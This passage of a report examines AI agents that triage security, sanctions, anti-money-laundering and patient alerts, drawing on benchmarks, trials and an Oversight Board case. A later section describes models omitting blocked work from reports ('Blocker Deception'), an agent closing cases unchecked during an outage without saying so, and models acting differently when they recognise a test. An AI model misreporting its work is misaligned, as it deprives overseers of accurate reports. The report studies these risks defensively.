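### Where the improvement came from

The attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were unusually easy to tell apart from the harmless ones. Two detection rules for rejected web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line program that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have written that program without already knowing which alerts were attacks. On a real network, a company's own security scanner can also set off these rules, and much of triage is telling the scanner from an intruder.

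AIDA did poorly on the few attack alerts of other kinds. It missed all three alerts from service scanning, in which an intruder probes a machine to see which programs respond, and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. Three of its seven misses had log lines identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number, so the attack could not have been identified from the line alone.

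Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying how other agents failed on these 1,247 alerts. They refined its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same four days. A fairer test left the instructions unchanged and used a second staged attack with 337 alerts, 20 of them attack-related. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms. It missed one request from a sweep in which the intruder guessed directory names. The Strategist searched for the exact path in that request, which the intruder had tried only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same limited evidence and agreed to close the case. A search for the sender's address might have found the rest of the sweep.

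The debate between the components probably wasn't what kept attack alerts from being closed. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the system never used its option to ask for more evidence. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related, the Strategist alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The full system raised one false alarm instead of five, but processed more than five times as much text. At the study's prices, the extra text cost roughly $7 for each false alarm avoided.

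The low miss rate therefore came mostly from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions are to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, to try other search terms and time windows after an empty result, and to look for signs of attack in the alert itself. It also works from the Executor's records, which distinguish searches that found nothing from searches that failed. The experiment doesn't show which of these matters most, but a team could adopt all of them for much less than the full system costs.

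Tsegai and colleagues did not run AIDA on any of the leading models of 2026, but they tested it on the 300-alert subset using five models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, matched GPT-4.1's totals exactly. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of the attack alerts. Because the same procedure can produce very different results with different models, a team that changes its model should repeat its tests.

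### Newer models on sanctions and money laundering

Tests in banking have used more recent models. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, studied alerts raised when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. A written policy allowed the agent to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. This evidence could be a birth date that conflicted with every birth date in the list entry, or a truly different name. Spelling variants and small date discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month, did not count.

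Huyut tested three open-weight models on invented customers, some of them modeled on real people on the British and European Union lists. The models sent far fewer innocent customers to investigators than a fixed rule that checked only the birth date. The rule escalated 298 of the 1,653 innocent customers with alerts, while Gemma 4 31B, the model that escalated the fewest, escalated 7. But the models cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people whose alerts they saw.

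Before the test, Huyut registered a safety standard that allowed the models to miss at most two percentage points more than the rule. All three models met it, but only because of a mistake in the test data. Twenty-one customers who were meant to have small date discrepancies had real conflicts instead, and the rule had correctly cleared them. With those customers removed, the rule missed nobody and none of the models met the standard.

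The models' mistakes had different causes, and some would be easy to prevent:

| Model | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Wrongly found a date conflict | Wrongly found a different name | Cleared the alert against its own findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Qwen usually identified the name correctly as a variant and the dates as compatible, but cleared the alert anyway. Someone who read only its reasons would have found nothing wrong. A few lines of code can catch that error by comparing the agent's findings with its decision. Code can also compare the dates without a language model. If nothing else changed, those two controls would have reduced the misses to 3, 1 and 11. Huyut recommends both but did not test them together.

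The exact rates are uncertain because the customers were invented. A larger problem was that the basic name search raised no alert for 6.9% of the listed people, so the agent never received their cases and no closure standard could help with them.

Money-laundering investigations are harder, because the agent has to interpret a pattern of transactions instead of comparing two records. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a December 2026 benchmark in which Bretton AI, a company that sells AI services to banks, tested 14 models, including several of the strongest available, on 79 cases. A model passed a case only if it made the right escalation decision and wrote an accurate record that could justify it. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate at 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 37%. On cases with ten or more counterparties (people or firms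 on the other side of the transactions), the average pass rate was 13%.

The best model's 43% pass rate is not the share of launderers it caught. Across all the models, decisions matched those of human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts had both a matching decision and an adequate record, so more than half of the matching decisions lacked an adequate record. Randall doesn't give the share of suspicious cases that the models wrongly closed, the figure that matters most for automatic closure. However, eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity.

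The errors also differed from those in ALERT-BENCH. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgment rather than mistakes about the data. An agent can therefore run every necessary search and still misread the results.

### Patient readings and uncertain answers

In medicine, even the people who label cases often disagree about the right answer. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested Sentinel, an agent that reviews blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from patients at home. AnsibleHealth built Sentinel and ran the study. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and could look up a patient's medications, diagnoses, past readings and clinical notes. It sorted 500 readings into four classes, from "not an issue" to "emergency".

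Three clinicians from a panel of six also classified each reading, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. Two clinicians classifying the same reading agreed only 60% of the time, and Kim and colleagues excluded the 33 readings on which all three chose different classes. Nobody checked what later happened to the patients. The study therefore measures agreement with clinicians, and closing a reading that most of them underrated would count as correct.

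In the study's headline result, Sentinel detected 97.5% of emergencies (39 of 40), but that comparison counts some readings more than once and leaves out those on which the reference clinicians disagreed. Measured against the reference clinicians' simple majority vote, it detected 23 of 24. With so few emergencies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

A broader measure is more useful for deciding whether to close a case. The clinicians thought that 104 readings needed action within a day, and Sentinel gave 12 of them a lower priority. A system of fixed thresholds missed 2, but it raised 148 false alarms, compared with Sentinel's 52. An organization with enough staff to handle the extra alarms might reasonably prefer the thresholds.

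Sentinel also did less work on the cases it considered harmless, averaging 8.7 lookups before "not an issue" and 14.2 before "emergency". Kim and colleagues consider the extra care appropriate for serious cases, but this is the reverse of AIDA's pattern, and it means that the decisions clinicians may never review have the least evidence behind them. Sentinel did check the same five sources for every reading, including the patient's medications and past measurements, so every case received a basic investigation.

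The follow-up checks had a similar gap, because they left out the 38 readings that Sentinel had rated less serious than the majority did. Two physicians reexamined the 17 readings that Sentinel had overrated the most relative to the majority, and eventually agreed that all 17 deserved more concern than the majority had shown. They could read the agent's reasoning, which may have influenced them. For an agent that closes cases, the readings it rated less serious should be examined first.

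### A record for each closure

Before closing a case, the agent should write a short, specific record of what it searched, what it found, what it could not check and what would reopen the case. Suppose the forty malformed web requests from the start of this report did come from the company's own scanner.

| Part of the record | Enough to close | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | All requests from the address in the past 30 days; the scanner's addresses and schedule; other alerts on the server that day | "Looked for related activity" |
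| Findings | The address belongs to the scanner, the requests match its test list, and they began at the scheduled time | "No suspicious activity found" |
| Gaps | The change log was offline, so the agent could not see who approved this week's scan | None listed |
| Reopening conditions | The address sends requests outside the scheduled hours, or the scanner itself triggers an alert | None listed |

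Software should fill in the list of searches from its own logs, as AIDA's Executor does, because a language model's account of its work may be wrong. The organization should also set the minimum searches for each type of case. If a required search fails to run, it belongs under gaps, since it can't support any conclusion. If it runs but finds nothing, the agent should check that it wasn't too narrow, for example by searching for the sender's address as well as the exact path.

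Before closing a case, an agent should ideally find a harmless explanation that an independent record confirms, such as the scanner's schedule. Without one, it can still close the case if it has completed every required search, the alert itself shows no sign of an attack, and the remaining chance of a real attack is too low to justify a review. The larger the possible loss, the lower that chance must be. Few organizations can estimate very small probabilities for a single case, so most will have to check their estimates against reviewed samples of similar closures.

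Some missing information doesn't affect whether a case can be closed. In the example, the harmless explanation holds without the approval because the address, the requests and the timing all match. If the address were unknown and the agent couldn't open the list of company scanners, the outcome would depend on the missing information. Agents often face this second kind of gap. Tsegai and colleagues point out that some activity stays ambiguous until someone supplies information about the organization, such as account roles or approved maintenance, which AIDA's tools did not provide.

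Reopening conditions are useful only if software watches for them. The simplest condition is a new alert involving the same machine, account or customer. Several weak alerts can together be strong evidence of an attack, but an agent that has permanently closed the first two will judge the third without considering them.

As a last step, software should check that the decision follows from the record. It should block a closure if a required search is missing or if the agent's own findings warrant escalation, as they did in most of Qwen's misses.

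Some cases will fail this standard without showing any sign of an attack, and they need their own status. *CORTEX*, a security triage system that uses several agents, sorts alerts into "actionable" and "non-actionable" and puts those with insufficient evidence in the second group, alongside false alarms. AIDA has no category for them either, because its Judge must either escalate or dismiss a case in the last round. An agent that can't establish that a case is harmless should mark it unresolved and leave it open, even when no reviewer is free to take it.

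## What the agent should do when the queue overflows

An unresolved case needs a reviewer, and the invented organization rarely has one available. Suppose its agent investigates all 10,000 of a day's cases and finds enough evidence to close 8,595 as harmless. The other 1,405 should go to a person. At ten minutes each, they would take 234 hours, but the reviewers have only 75 hours left after the 50 audit cases, enough to read the 450 highest-ranked cases. That leaves 955 cases that the agent can't call harmless and nobody has time to review.

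The agent should work through the following seven steps in order for those 955 cases, rather than just closing them, which would be easiest.

1. Measure the shortfall. The agent compares the hours of work waiting with the hours reviewers have, for each class of case and each deadline. In the example the gap is 159 hours. A team can also have enough hours for the whole day and still run short before noon, when the payments go out.
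2. Merge true duplicates. Two alerts are true duplicates if they come from the same event and one answer has to be right for both. Alerts that merely look alike don't qualify. Each merged alert stays attached to the surviving case, so that a reviewer can separate them again.
3. Protect the mandatory classes. These cases go to a person first. If they alone exceed the reviewers' capacity, the agent should contact the manager on duty at once instead of waiting for the daily report.
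4. Take protective steps, but only reversible ones that the organization has authorized.
5. Hold or close the remaining cases under rules that people have set. The rules should fix how long each class may wait and what happens then. With about 950 new cases a day and a 30-day limit, the organization would have some 28,500 cases open at any time. A case that reaches the limit should close as "expired without review".
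6. Report the shortfall to somebody who can add staff or accept the risk. The reviewers already know that they are behind.
7. Reopen cases when evidence or capacity arrives. The reopening conditions that apply to closed cases should apply to held ones too, and a newly discovered attack method is a reason to search both groups for signs of it. When a reviewer comes free, the held cases should compete with the new ones on what a review is worth now. A payment that has already left may be worth little, while an intruder who got in last week may still be there.

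### Protective steps that buy time

An agent might hold a payment for a day, require a second login check, limit how far a post spreads or ask a patient to repeat a reading. Each of these steps also burdens people who have done nothing wrong. If 15 of the 955 waiting cases are real problems, a step applied to all of them would affect 940 harmless cases.

Suppose a one-day hold on a $10,000 payment costs an honest customer $20 in trouble. If the chance of fraud is 2%, the hold can prevent an expected loss of $200, so it is worth taking. If the chance is 0.1%, it can prevent an expected loss of only $10, so it isn't. The break-even point is about 0.2%. But the hold prevents a loss only if somebody uses the extra day to check the payment, for instance by calling the customer or reviewing the case the next morning.

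Published guidance for general-purpose models is similar. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public description of how its models should behave. It tells models to limit side effects by minimizing irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, avoiding bad surprises and preferring what people can undo, while still weighing speed. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, the guidance on side effects is now a default that a user can explicitly override. An organization that wants a firm limit should therefore build it into the agent's permissions, so that the agent cannot delete an account however long the queue gets.

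Two of the additions Mowshowitz describes apply well to triage. A model should not get around a restriction by delegating, so an agent without authority to freeze accounts shouldn't ask another agent to do it. A model should also treat its side effects as real even when the task looks like a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

### Why "harmless" and "not reviewed" must be separate outcomes

Many systems would put both "investigated and found harmless" and "not reviewed for lack of capacity" under "closed", even though a case nobody reviewed may still be harmful or harmless. Suppose that, of the 20 true cases ranked too low to be sent to reviewers, the agent found 5 harmless and left 15 waiting.

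| Outcome | Cases | True cases | Reviews needed to find one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated and found harmless | 8,595 | 5 | 1,719 |
| Not reviewed for lack of capacity | 955 | 15 | 64 |
| Both under one "closed" label | 9,550 | 20 | 478 |

On a quiet day the team might have time for 60 extra reviews. With separate labels, reviewers can use them on the waiting cases and find about one true case. With a single label, they would draw from all 9,550 cases and find about one true case every eight quiet days.

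Separate labels also help managers address the shortage of reviewers. Reading every case that no person sees would take nearly 200 more people, which no organization will hire. Reading only the waiting cases would take about 20 more. That is still a lot for a team of ten, but managers can discuss it. They might also find that a better data source would let the agent settle half of those cases without new staff.

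Mislabeled cases can also harm the next version of the agent. If a developer trains it on past outcomes, and 955 unread cases a day are labeled "harmless", it learns to dismiss similar cases.

For the same reasons, the agent must not loosen its closure standard to fit the staff available. Suppose two of the ten reviewers call in sick and capacity falls from 500 cases to 400. An agent that closes whatever the team can't read would now call another 100 cases harmless, though nothing about those cases has changed. The true cases among them would go unread either way, but closing them would also keep the larger shortage out of the statistics.

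Capacity should affect how far down the ranking reviewers read, and the agent can raise that cutoff from hour to hour when the queue is long. The evidence the agent needs before calling a case harmless should instead depend on the possible loss and the normal cost of a review, and people should set that threshold in advance. A case that falls between the two thresholds deserves a review but won't get one, so it needs its own label.

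### Meta's automatic closures

Meta kept in force a rule that closed cases to save reviewers' time, and a ruling on one Instagram post shows what can happen as a result. The ruling came from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. In September 2020, a user posted a meme of a cartoon character with a list of false claims about the Holocaust, including that six million Jewish people could not have been murdered. The post stayed up even after Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial the following month.

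Users reported the post six times. Two reports reached human reviewers, who found no violation. Automated systems handled the other four, and either classified the post as acceptable or closed the report under what Meta called its COVID-19 automation policies. Meta had introduced these policies at the start of the pandemic in 2020 to reduce the number of reports going to human reviewers. The policies closed certain review jobs automatically but kept potentially "high-risk" ones open, which made those jobs something like a protected class. This was defensible as an emergency measure.

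One of the six reports came in May 2023. When Meta left the post up, the user appealed, and the same policies closed the appeal automatically. By then the pandemic was more than three years old, and the World Health Organization had recently declared the emergency over. After the user took the case to the Board, Meta looked again, decided it had left the post up in error, and removed it.

The Board recommended that Meta publicly confirm whether it had fully ended all of its COVID-19 automation policies. The Board would consider this done once Meta published information on each policy and when it ended. The Board also asked Meta to measure how accurately it enforces its ban on Holocaust denial. Meta's reviewers could label a violating post only as "hate speech", so nobody could calculate an error rate for Holocaust denial from the labels.

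In *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024, Meta replied that it no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's shortage of reviewers, though it still used automation for other reasons. It said the configuration had changed, but the internal COVID-19 label had stayed because it was built into the systems and would have been hard to change. Meta conceded that its earlier answers to the Board could have been clearer on this point. It agreed to analyze its accuracy on Holocaust denial in selected markets and share the results with the Board, but kept the broader label for everyday use because that label made the classifiers work better.

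Meta said it was implementing the first recommendation in full, but its reply named no individual policies and gave no end dates. So the public learned that the pandemic rule was over, but not when it had ended or how many reports and appeals it had closed. An organization can avoid this by giving every capacity rule an owner, a running count of the cases it closes, and an expiry date, so that the rule ends unless someone decides to renew it.

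Users whose appeals this technology closes also get a different notice now. It no longer mentions COVID-19 and instead calls the closure "a standard decision made by our technology as intended". If no person or system has weighed the appeal, that wording presents a lack of capacity as a decision. Telling users that nobody had reviewed their appeal would have been more informative.

Two human reviewers cleared the post, so the closures alone can't be blamed. More human reviews might have ended the same way. The four automated outcomes are also combined into one figure, so we can't tell how often the software judged the post and how often it closed the report without judging it.

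### A shortfall notice

The manager who receives the report should be able to read it in a minute. For the invented organization, after the random audit sample has taken 45 of the cases found harmless and 5 of those left waiting, it could look like this:

> **Review shortfall, Tuesday**
>
> Detectors flagged 10,000 cases. I escalated 450 by rank, with all mandatory cases first, and sampled 50 at random from the rest. No person saw the other 9,500. I investigated 8,550 of those and found them harmless. I could not establish that the remaining 950 are harmless, so they are open, marked "not reviewed for lack of capacity", and will expire in 30 days. I merged no duplicates. I placed one-day holds on 12 payments, which end at 9:00 tomorrow unless someone extends them. Reviewing the 950 would take about 158 hours, and we do not know how many are true cases. Could you add review hours, or confirm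 by noon that these cases can wait?

The numbers add up to 10,000, and software should check this every day. If the total is 9,960, then 40 cases have left the queue by a route nobody has listed.

A company's lawyers may not want this notice to exist. If one of the 950 cases turns out to be a serious fraud, a regulator or a plaintiff will have dated proof that the company had a warning and chose not to look. Without the notice, the company might say that it never knew, so a cautious manager would understandably prefer a single "closed" label.

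The detector's logs already contain the alert and the time it arrived, so the company can't remove the warning by leaving out that nobody reviewed it. It would only lose the evidence that it ranked its cases sensibly, protected the worst ones and asked for more staff. Marking unread cases as harmless is even riskier, because it makes the record false. U.S. Bank hid the limits on its money-laundering alerts from its regulator, and had to answer for both the limits and the concealment. Lawyers can reasonably decide who receives the notice, how long the company keeps it and how to word it, none of which requires changing a case's outcome. Access to the notice does need limits, because a list of the classes of cases that nobody reads would be very useful to a criminal.

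### Whether the model will report what it could not do

A notice like this depends on the agent mentioning its own unfinished work, which developers say they want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment where instructions run out, along with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the revised Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. An agent that files 950 unread cases under "harmless" is not truthful about any of these.

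The new Spec also has a section on human oversight. According to Mowshowitz, it says a model should support oversight and correction, keep its actions legible, and flag signs that oversight has broken down and any disagreement it has with a decision. It should warn people about a bad choice without overruling them. So if managers decide that waiting cases expire after seven days, the agent should tell them what problems it expects and follow the rule, without quietly keeping cases open longer or closing them sooner.

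Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue. Neither approach specifies how long a suspicious transfer at a bank may wait or who should be told about it, so whoever runs the agent has to write those instructions.

Models also fall short of what their developers ask, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in OpenAI's November 2026 tests, the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this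 problem under "Blocker Deception".

In triage, the equivalent of the missing file might be a log server that was down for an hour. If the outage keeps the agent from running a required search on 300 cases, the agent might close them using the evidence it has and deliver a tidy report that doesn't mention the outage, so a reader would have no reason to ask about it. The tests didn't involve review queues, so they don't measure how often a triage agent would do this. But they do show that a newer and more capable model can be worse at reporting such problems than the one it replaces.

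OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A triage agent's instructions should likewise require it to list every failed search and every case it could not settle. Ordinary software should calculate the notice's counts directly from the queue, and the agent should explain them.

Before relying on an agent's reports, a team can switch off a data source in a test queue, send in more cases than the reviewers can handle, and check whether the agent reports both problems. A good result is only partly reassuring, because an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the model's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. The team can partly address this by also comparing the agent's reports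 with the software's counts on ordinary working days.

### How much authority to close

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what the agent should do with the 8,550 cases it investigated and found harmless. It could leave them open with a recommendation, close only those in low-risk classes, or close them all. Whichever it does, the reviewers still read 500 cases, and the 950 unsettled ones stay marked as unreviewed.

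One reason to let the agent only recommend is that a wrong closure is hard to notice. A procedure can also work well with one model and badly with another, as AIDA did. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence. In that 2023 attack, intruders got malware into the official version of a widely used business phone program, so an agent that checked whether the program came from its real maker would have found that it did.

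How much this caution helps depends on whether anyone acts on the recommendations. If reviewers have to confirm all 10,000 verdicts in the time they have, they get 30 seconds for each. In the example, the agent is wrong about one in 1,719 of the cases it calls harmless, so a reviewer would have to stay alert through more than 14 hours of correct verdicts, on average, to reach one mistake, and then spot it in 30 seconds. Tired people miss cases too, and so do people with more time, like the two who cleared the post on Instagram. If reviewers don't confirm the verdicts, the cases sit unread and nobody is protected. Recommending makes most sense for a new agent, while the team measures how often it is wrong, or for a queue short enough for people to read properly.

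Letting the agent close low-risk classes of cases puts a person back in charge of a decision that people can make. Nobody can check 8,550 verdicts, but a manager can decide that failed logins followed by a successful password reset are safe to close and that alerts about administrator accounts are not. If a class turns out to be unsafe to close, the manager can withdraw permission for it and leave the other permissions in place. If the permitted classes contain 7,000 of the 8,550 cases, the other 1,550 stay open, and reviewers can find them separately from the 950.

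A detector's severity label isn't enough to show that a class of cases is low-risk, since Intezer traced some confirmed incidents to low-severity alerts. Attackers may also shift to any class they know people have stopped reviewing. A class should count as low-risk only if its possible losses are small and people have reviewed a random sample of its cases and found very few true positives. Even then, the agent should close a case only if that case also meets the evidence standard.

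Supporters of full authority can reply that an alert's class is a crude substitute for an investigation. An agent that investigates may find a complete, confirmed explanation for an alert about an administrator account but none for a routine failed login, and a rule based only on class would miss this. Supporters can also cite Aubley (2026), who argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* for letting AI detect and fix threats on its own because it works at machine speed and intruders can spread within half an hour. If the agent makes fewer mistakes than hurried reviewers, requiring their approval adds delay and possibly errors.

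That argument would be convincing if the agent's miss rate were well measured in every class of case it closes, but few organizations have such measurements. An agent's mistakes can be harder to contain than a person's, because human reviewers have different blind spots, while a single agent applies the same one to every similar case. The agent also reads text that attackers wrote, and an attacker who finds wording that gets one alert closed can use it again. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised Spec lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, and a triage agent faces that risk in every suspicious email it opens.

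For most organizations, closing by class is the better starting point. It removes thousands of well-explained cases from the queue without relying on an unmeasured error rate for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The list of permitted classes can grow as reviewers check more samples, and in some organizations it may eventually cover nearly everything the agent handles. It should also shrink when a new model, a new data source or a change in what attackers do could make earlier samples a poor guide. The agent should then only make recommendations in the affected classes until reviewers have checked a new sample.

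## Handing cases to reviewers

Some cases will still go to people, however much authority the agent has to close them. In the invented organization, 80 of the day's 100 true cases reach a reviewer, and all 80 count toward recall as soon as they arrive. But if a reviewer closes one as harmless, it is missed just as it would be if the agent had closed it. Reviewers make this mistake when they are tired or rushed, or when the agent has already told them the case is harmless.

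### When reviewers follow the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran a randomized trial at Microsoft in which 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation, while a control group of 52 saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono gave one malicious email in each queue a false "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group, or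 2.7 times as often. The trial is probably the source of a claim by Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI investigators, that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them a case was safe.

A false verdict of "malicious" made little difference to analysts' judgments. When they saw one on a harmless email, 54% agreed with it, while 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided. Correct verdicts helped analysts clear 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% in the control group.

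The 46% figure comes from one planted email per analyst. The verdict may not explain the whole gap, because the emails marked harmless came last in that group's queue, while the control group saw its emails in random order. Trusting the agent was also reasonable on average. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and 19 out of 20 were correct in their queues.

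Bono concludes that people add little by reviewing emails the agent has called harmless, so the agent should close them itself, as Microsoft's product does. But automatic closure misses every attack the agent has called harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's false verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, and analysts who saw no verdict caught 83%. The same results could therefore support having analysts keep reviewing these emails without seeing the verdict.

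Most escalated cases are ones the agent considers suspicious, so false reassurance matters most for cases that reach a person for some other reason. These include mandatory classes, the audit sample and cases like B, which have a small chance of a huge loss. Suppose the agent marks 60 of the 80 true cases as likely attacks and the other 20 as probably harmless. At the rates in Bono's trial, reviewers who see these verdicts would recognize 88% of the 60 and 54% of the 20, about 64 in all. Reviewers who don't see them would recognize 82% and 83%, about 66 in all. The totals are nearly equal, but when reviewers see the verdicts, more of the cases they miss are ones the agent also misjudged, and catching those is a large part of why people review cases.

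Experiments in medicine have produced both larger and smaller effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

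Those radiologists were rating test images, and people may check more carefully when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels they thought an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work. A review screen creates the same incentive if it lets reviewers close a case in one click but requires a written justification to escalate it.

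Agents can still help reviewers. Cloud Security Alliance's *A Benchmark Study of AI Agents in the SOC* (2025) found that analysts using Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation tool, finished simulated cases 45% to 61% faster and with 22% to 29% higher accuracy. The handoff should keep that help while giving reviewers a fair chance of noticing when the agent is wrong.

### What belongs in the case file

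Reviewers need evidence that they can check quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research that includes five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A fluent paragraph on why a case is harmless doesn't meet that condition if the reviewer has to repeat every search to verify it.

A university security team ran into this problem with an agent that drafted its reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of research with the team, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. At first the agent described its search results accurately in text, but the other analysts used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot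 of each source page. Over the next two months, the analysts used the agent on 105 more tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. The language model could have invented a search result, but it worked only with text, so it could not have produced the screenshots.

Across all 108 tickets, these analysts kept at least part of the agent's text in 91% but its verdict in only 67%. Some of their corrections drew on knowledge that the agent lacked. For instance, it marked 15 alerts about a tunneling service as uncertain, and the analysts closed them as harmless because students often run such services on their own devices. In seven other tickets, the agent suspected an attack and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, but no analyst changed a "benign" verdict to "malicious". The agent's benign verdicts may all have been right, but automation bias would produce the same pattern,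 and nobody independently checked the outcomes.

In 26 tickets, the analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They may have been right to be more confident, but anyone who reopened such a ticket would not learn what the agent had failed to establish. The software should therefore store the agent's list of gaps separately from the report the analyst edits.

A good case file has five parts. In this invented example, an employee's mailbox has started forwarding invoices to an outside address.

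| Part, in order | Content |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The forwarding rule as the mail server stored it, the login that came before it, and the forwarded messages |
| Gaps in the search | The travel system was offline, so the agent doesn't know whether the employee was abroad |
| Reviewer's first judgment | Harmless, account takeover or can't tell |
| Agent's estimate | 15% chance of a takeover; about 15 in 100 past cases with this score were takeovers |
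| Strongest reason against the agent's view | The agent leans toward "harmless" because the outside address belongs to the company's accountants, but the login came from a country where the employee had never signed in |

The reviewer sees the evidence and the gaps first because they don't reveal the agent's conclusion. The counterargument does, so it has to come after the reviewer's first judgment. An agent arguing against itself may choose a weak objection, so the counterargument can come from a separate model, like the Adversary that Tsegai and colleagues built into AIDA.

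The estimate should be a calibrated probability, but reviewers also need to know what chance justifies action. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing a cutoff that depends on the cost of each kind of error:

cutoff = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If resetting the mailbox and calling the employee costs $300, and a missed takeover costs $10,000, the reviewer should act when the chance of a takeover is above about 3%. A 15% chance is five times that cutoff, but the label "probably harmless" would also be accurate and would suggest closing the case. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their idea only in simulation, with fixed rules standing in for analysts, so how people would respond to such a cutoff is still unknown.

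There is a little evidence from people about other parts of the file. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 24 analysts and security students sort 16 simulated alerts each, with a different form of explanation for every four. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence bar and 71% with a short written reason. A statement of what would have changed the AI's recommendation, which is close to a counterargument, raised accuracy to 78%, but the task took 21 seconds instead of 17. A confidence bar that opened to show the reasons did best, at 82% in 19 seconds. The written reason alone was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and calls the resulting guidelines preliminary because the study was small.

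### Showing the verdict before or after

Asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the AI's has had only a modest measured benefit against automation bias. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On findings where experts usually agree, those who diagnosed first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94% against 96%. With so few radiologists, either difference could be chance.

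People who decide first can also become attached to their own answer. The radiologists in the second group changed only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them, even though the AI was more accurate overall. A first judgment also doesn't always protect a correct answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25% in 38 of 560 assessments, while right advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which committing first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three measures of this kind failed.

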